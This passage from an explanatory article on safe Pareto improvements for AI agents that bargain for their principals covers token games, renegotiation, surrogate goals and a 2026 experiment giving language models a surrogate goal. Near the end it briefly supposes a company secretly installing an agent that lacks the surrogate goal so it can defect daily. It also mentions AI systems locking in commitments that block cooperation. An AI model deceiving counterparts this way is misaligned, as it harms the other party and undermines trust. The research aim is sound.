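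Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) developed the formal theory in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. Principals have representatives play a game for them, and may jointly tell them to consider only some of the moves and to value the outcomes differently. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study another version, the *token game*. The agents choose between moves that have no effect of their own, such as words on paper, and their principals have committed in advance to what they will do after each combination of moves.

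*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) adds payments between the players. The method gives the following result for the depot's two schedules.

| What the agents write down | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs in the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both write B | 4, 1 | 4, 1 |
| Both write S | 2, 2 | 3, 2 |
| One writes B and the other S | 0, 0 | 2, 0 |

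If both agents write S, the companies use the more productive schedule B, and the row company pays the column company 1. If the agents disagree, the companies use B on 40% of days, chosen at random, and leave the depot idle on the other days. The column company then passes its earnings to the row company, so the row company averages 2 and the column company averages 0.

Leaving the depot idle preserves the incentives of the original game, though it looks wasteful. Each of the row company's payoffs is half its old value plus 2, so S is still halfway between a clash and B. The column company's payoffs haven't changed. Whatever an agent expects its counterpart to do, its best choice is therefore the same in both games. If the agents play both games the same way as a result, neither company can lose from the change, and the companies never had to agree on which schedule is fair or predict how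 their agents would play.

The theory explains why only the row company gains. When both agents write B, the companies already have the highest possible total, so neither company's payoff can change there without one of them losing. The column company's payoff there is 1, which lies between its other two payoffs, 0 and 2. If its payoffs must stay in proportion and the 1 is fixed, raising either of the other two lowers the other. The column company therefore loses nothing by accepting this arrangement, but it has no positive reason to accept.

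Sauerberg and Oesterheld also add an outside investor. The companies always use schedule B, which earns 5 in total, and pay each other so that each ends up with its payoff from the original game. That leaves a surplus of 1 if both agents write S and 5 if they disagree. The companies can't keep the surplus without changing their agents' incentives, so they sell the investor the right to it in advance.

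If the agents randomise as they would in the mixed equilibrium of the original game, they disagree five times in nine and both write S twice in nine, so the surplus averages 3. If an investor pays 3 and the companies share it equally, their average payoffs rise from 1.33 and 0.67 to 2.83 and 2.17, which add up to the full 5. Only the investor has to make a forecast. The companies must keep the price hidden until after the game, so that the agents can't infer from it what the investor expects, and the investor mustn't be able to influence the play.

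Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several kinds of improvement on random two-player games, using 50,000 games for each size from three to nine moves per player. They did not test the kind that involves an investor. Token games with payments produced more frequent and larger improvements than earlier methods. But many games have several safe improvements that favour different players, so the players must bargain over which to use. Payments generally made this bargaining harder, because they let one player gain at the other's expense. If the bargaining fails, the players only fall back on the original game.

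### Renegotiating after a clash

Agents that can read each other's programs can look for a better outcome when their demands conflict. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, call this *renegotiation*. Each program first works out what it would do by default. If the defaults would lead to a wasteful outcome and both programs allow renegotiation, they replace that outcome with one that is better for both. According to *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, each transparent agent has its own incentive to do this and can secure at least what it would get from the efficient agreement it likes least.

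At the depot, the row company gets 2 from its less preferred schedule, S, and the column company gets 1 from its less preferred schedule, B. In a clash, the row company would therefore get at least 2 and the column company at least 1, instead of nothing.

The guarantee can't safely go much higher. If the row company got 2 from a clash, its agent would lose nothing by insisting on B instead of giving in and accepting 2, and if it got 2.5, its agent would do better to insist.

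Earlier, when a clash brought them nothing, each company deployed a stubborn agent with probability 1/3, and their average payoffs were 2.67 and 1.33. If renegotiation led both to always deploy stubborn agents, they would get only 2 and 1. Renegotiation is safe if the companies would have made the same demands without it, but it can make both worse off if they respond by demanding more. The token game avoids this problem by keeping the payoffs in proportion, but it leaves the depot idle on some days.

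In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni also warns that AI systems or their human supervisors may lock in commitments that rule out an improvement or weaken the other side's incentive to agree to one, especially in a commitment race.

### Surrogate goals

A *surrogate goal* is a safe Pareto improvement aimed specifically at threats. A principal gives its agent an extra goal that the principal doesn't care about, in the hope that others will threaten that goal instead of something the principal values. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work at the Center in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in a blog post a year later.

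Clifton illustrates the mechanism with the following payoffs, where the first number is for the target's principal and the second for the threatener.

| | Threaten the real goal | Threaten the surrogate goal | Make no threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Target's agent gives in** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **Target's agent refuses** | −10, −2 | 0, −1.9 | 0, 0 |

The agent counts a carried-out threat as a loss of 10 whether it targets the surrogate goal or the real one, so it is equally likely to give in to either. The threatener does slightly better by threatening the surrogate, because carrying out that threat lowers its own payoff by 1.9 instead of 2. Suppose the agent refuses one threat in five. Threats against the real goal then lower the principal's payoff by 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6 on average, and threats against the surrogate lower it by only 0.8 × 5 = 4. The threatener's average payoff rises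 from 3.6 to 3.62.

An agent with a surrogate goal gives in to extortion as often as before, and its principal still loses 5 each time. The principal benefits only when a threat fails. The threatener loses nothing from the change, so it has less reason to resist it than to resist an agent that ignores all threats.

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to give language models a surrogate goal. In one of their examples, a rival threatens to spend $100 on advertisements that attack a business unless its owner leaves the market. With the surrogate goal, the owner's agent should take a threat to burn $100 just as seriously. Burning the money would cost the rival the same amount but wouldn't hurt the business.

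The researchers wrote 101 scenarios with an ordinary threat and a matching threat to burn money. They asked each model for 20 responses to every threat and compared how often it gave in. Simply explaining the surrogate goal in the prompt worked poorly. Two other approaches worked much better:

- *Fine-tuning.* They trained a model to respond to a threat to burn money as it had previously responded to the matching ordinary threat.
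- *Three separate steps.* The model first checked whether a message contained a threat to burn money. If so, it rewrote the message as an ordinary threat. It then responded to the rewritten message in a fresh context that didn't mention surrogate goals.

Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour slightly better, but the three steps had fewer side effects. In another 1,216 scenarios, money was in danger of burning but nobody had made a threat, so the models should have behaved as they did before they received the goal. Their probability of saving the money shifted by roughly 1–5 percentage points with the three steps and about 9 with fine-tuning. With the simple prompt, it shifted by over 10 points when the models couldn't reason before answering.

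These tests used older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and the researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5. Current models might follow a simple prompt better. The experiments measured only how the target responded, not whether a threatener would believe the surrogate goal was real and switch to threatening it. The researchers suggest measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat.

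The hardest requirement is that the threatener believe the agent will give in to threats against the surrogate goal. It may suspect that the agent will refuse because the principal has nothing to lose, and the principal has an incentive to replace the agent with one that refuses. The threatener also has little reason to target the surrogate goal instead of the real one if both threats work equally well. Making the agent slightly less likely to give in to threats against the real goal would provide a reason, but the agent would then suffer more real harm from threateners who ignored the surrogate. Clifton adds that an agent might adopt a second surrogate goal to protect the first, then a third, each slightly more attractive to threaten than the last, until it gave away much more than it would have with only one.

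Real threats may also have no clear surrogate. A business could answer hostile advertisements with advertisements of its own, but there is no obvious equivalent response to burning money.

The same device could make mistaken punishment harmless. Suppose the depot's agents replaced jamming with an entry in a log, and each agent treated an entry as being as bad as a real attack. The vans would then keep charging as usual, even after a false alarm. But the log would deter only agents that cared about it. If one company secretly installed an agent that didn't, that agent could defect every day and earn 5 despite the entries. The other agent would have to check whether its counterpart really had the surrogate goal, and keep a real punishment for counterparts that didn't.

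### What each option requires

| Option | What the principals must agree on | What they must be able to check | Main remaining danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents that punish | What counts as defection | Each other's moves | False alarms and spirals |
| Merged agent | The welfare function, the weights and how to settle disagreements about facts | How the agent was built and who controls it | The losing side withdraws, or outsiders pay |
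| Shared mediator | Which mediator to use and how it chooses among improvements | That the mediator follows its rule | A biased choice among improvements |
| Token game or renegotiation | Which improvement to use | That both sides will honour the result | Agents demand more because a clash is less harmful |
| Surrogate goal | Nothing, if the target adopts it alone | That the agent takes threats against it as seriously as real ones | Extortion still pays |

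A merged agent suits principals that already share an authority that can enforce an agreement between them. The depot's owner controls the booking system, so it could run one agent for both companies, publish the weights and refuse bookings from any other agent. Two nations have no such authority above them, so each would have to trust that the other could not alter the shared system or leave it after a bet went against it. They might find it easier to agree on a safe improvement, which lets each side keep its own agent and most of its bargaining power.

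The options can also be combined. Before negotiating over a merged agent, the two companies could agree that if the talks fail, they will fall back on a token game instead of open conflict. As long as both honour that agreement, neither has to accept unfair weights just to stop the other from jamming its bookings.
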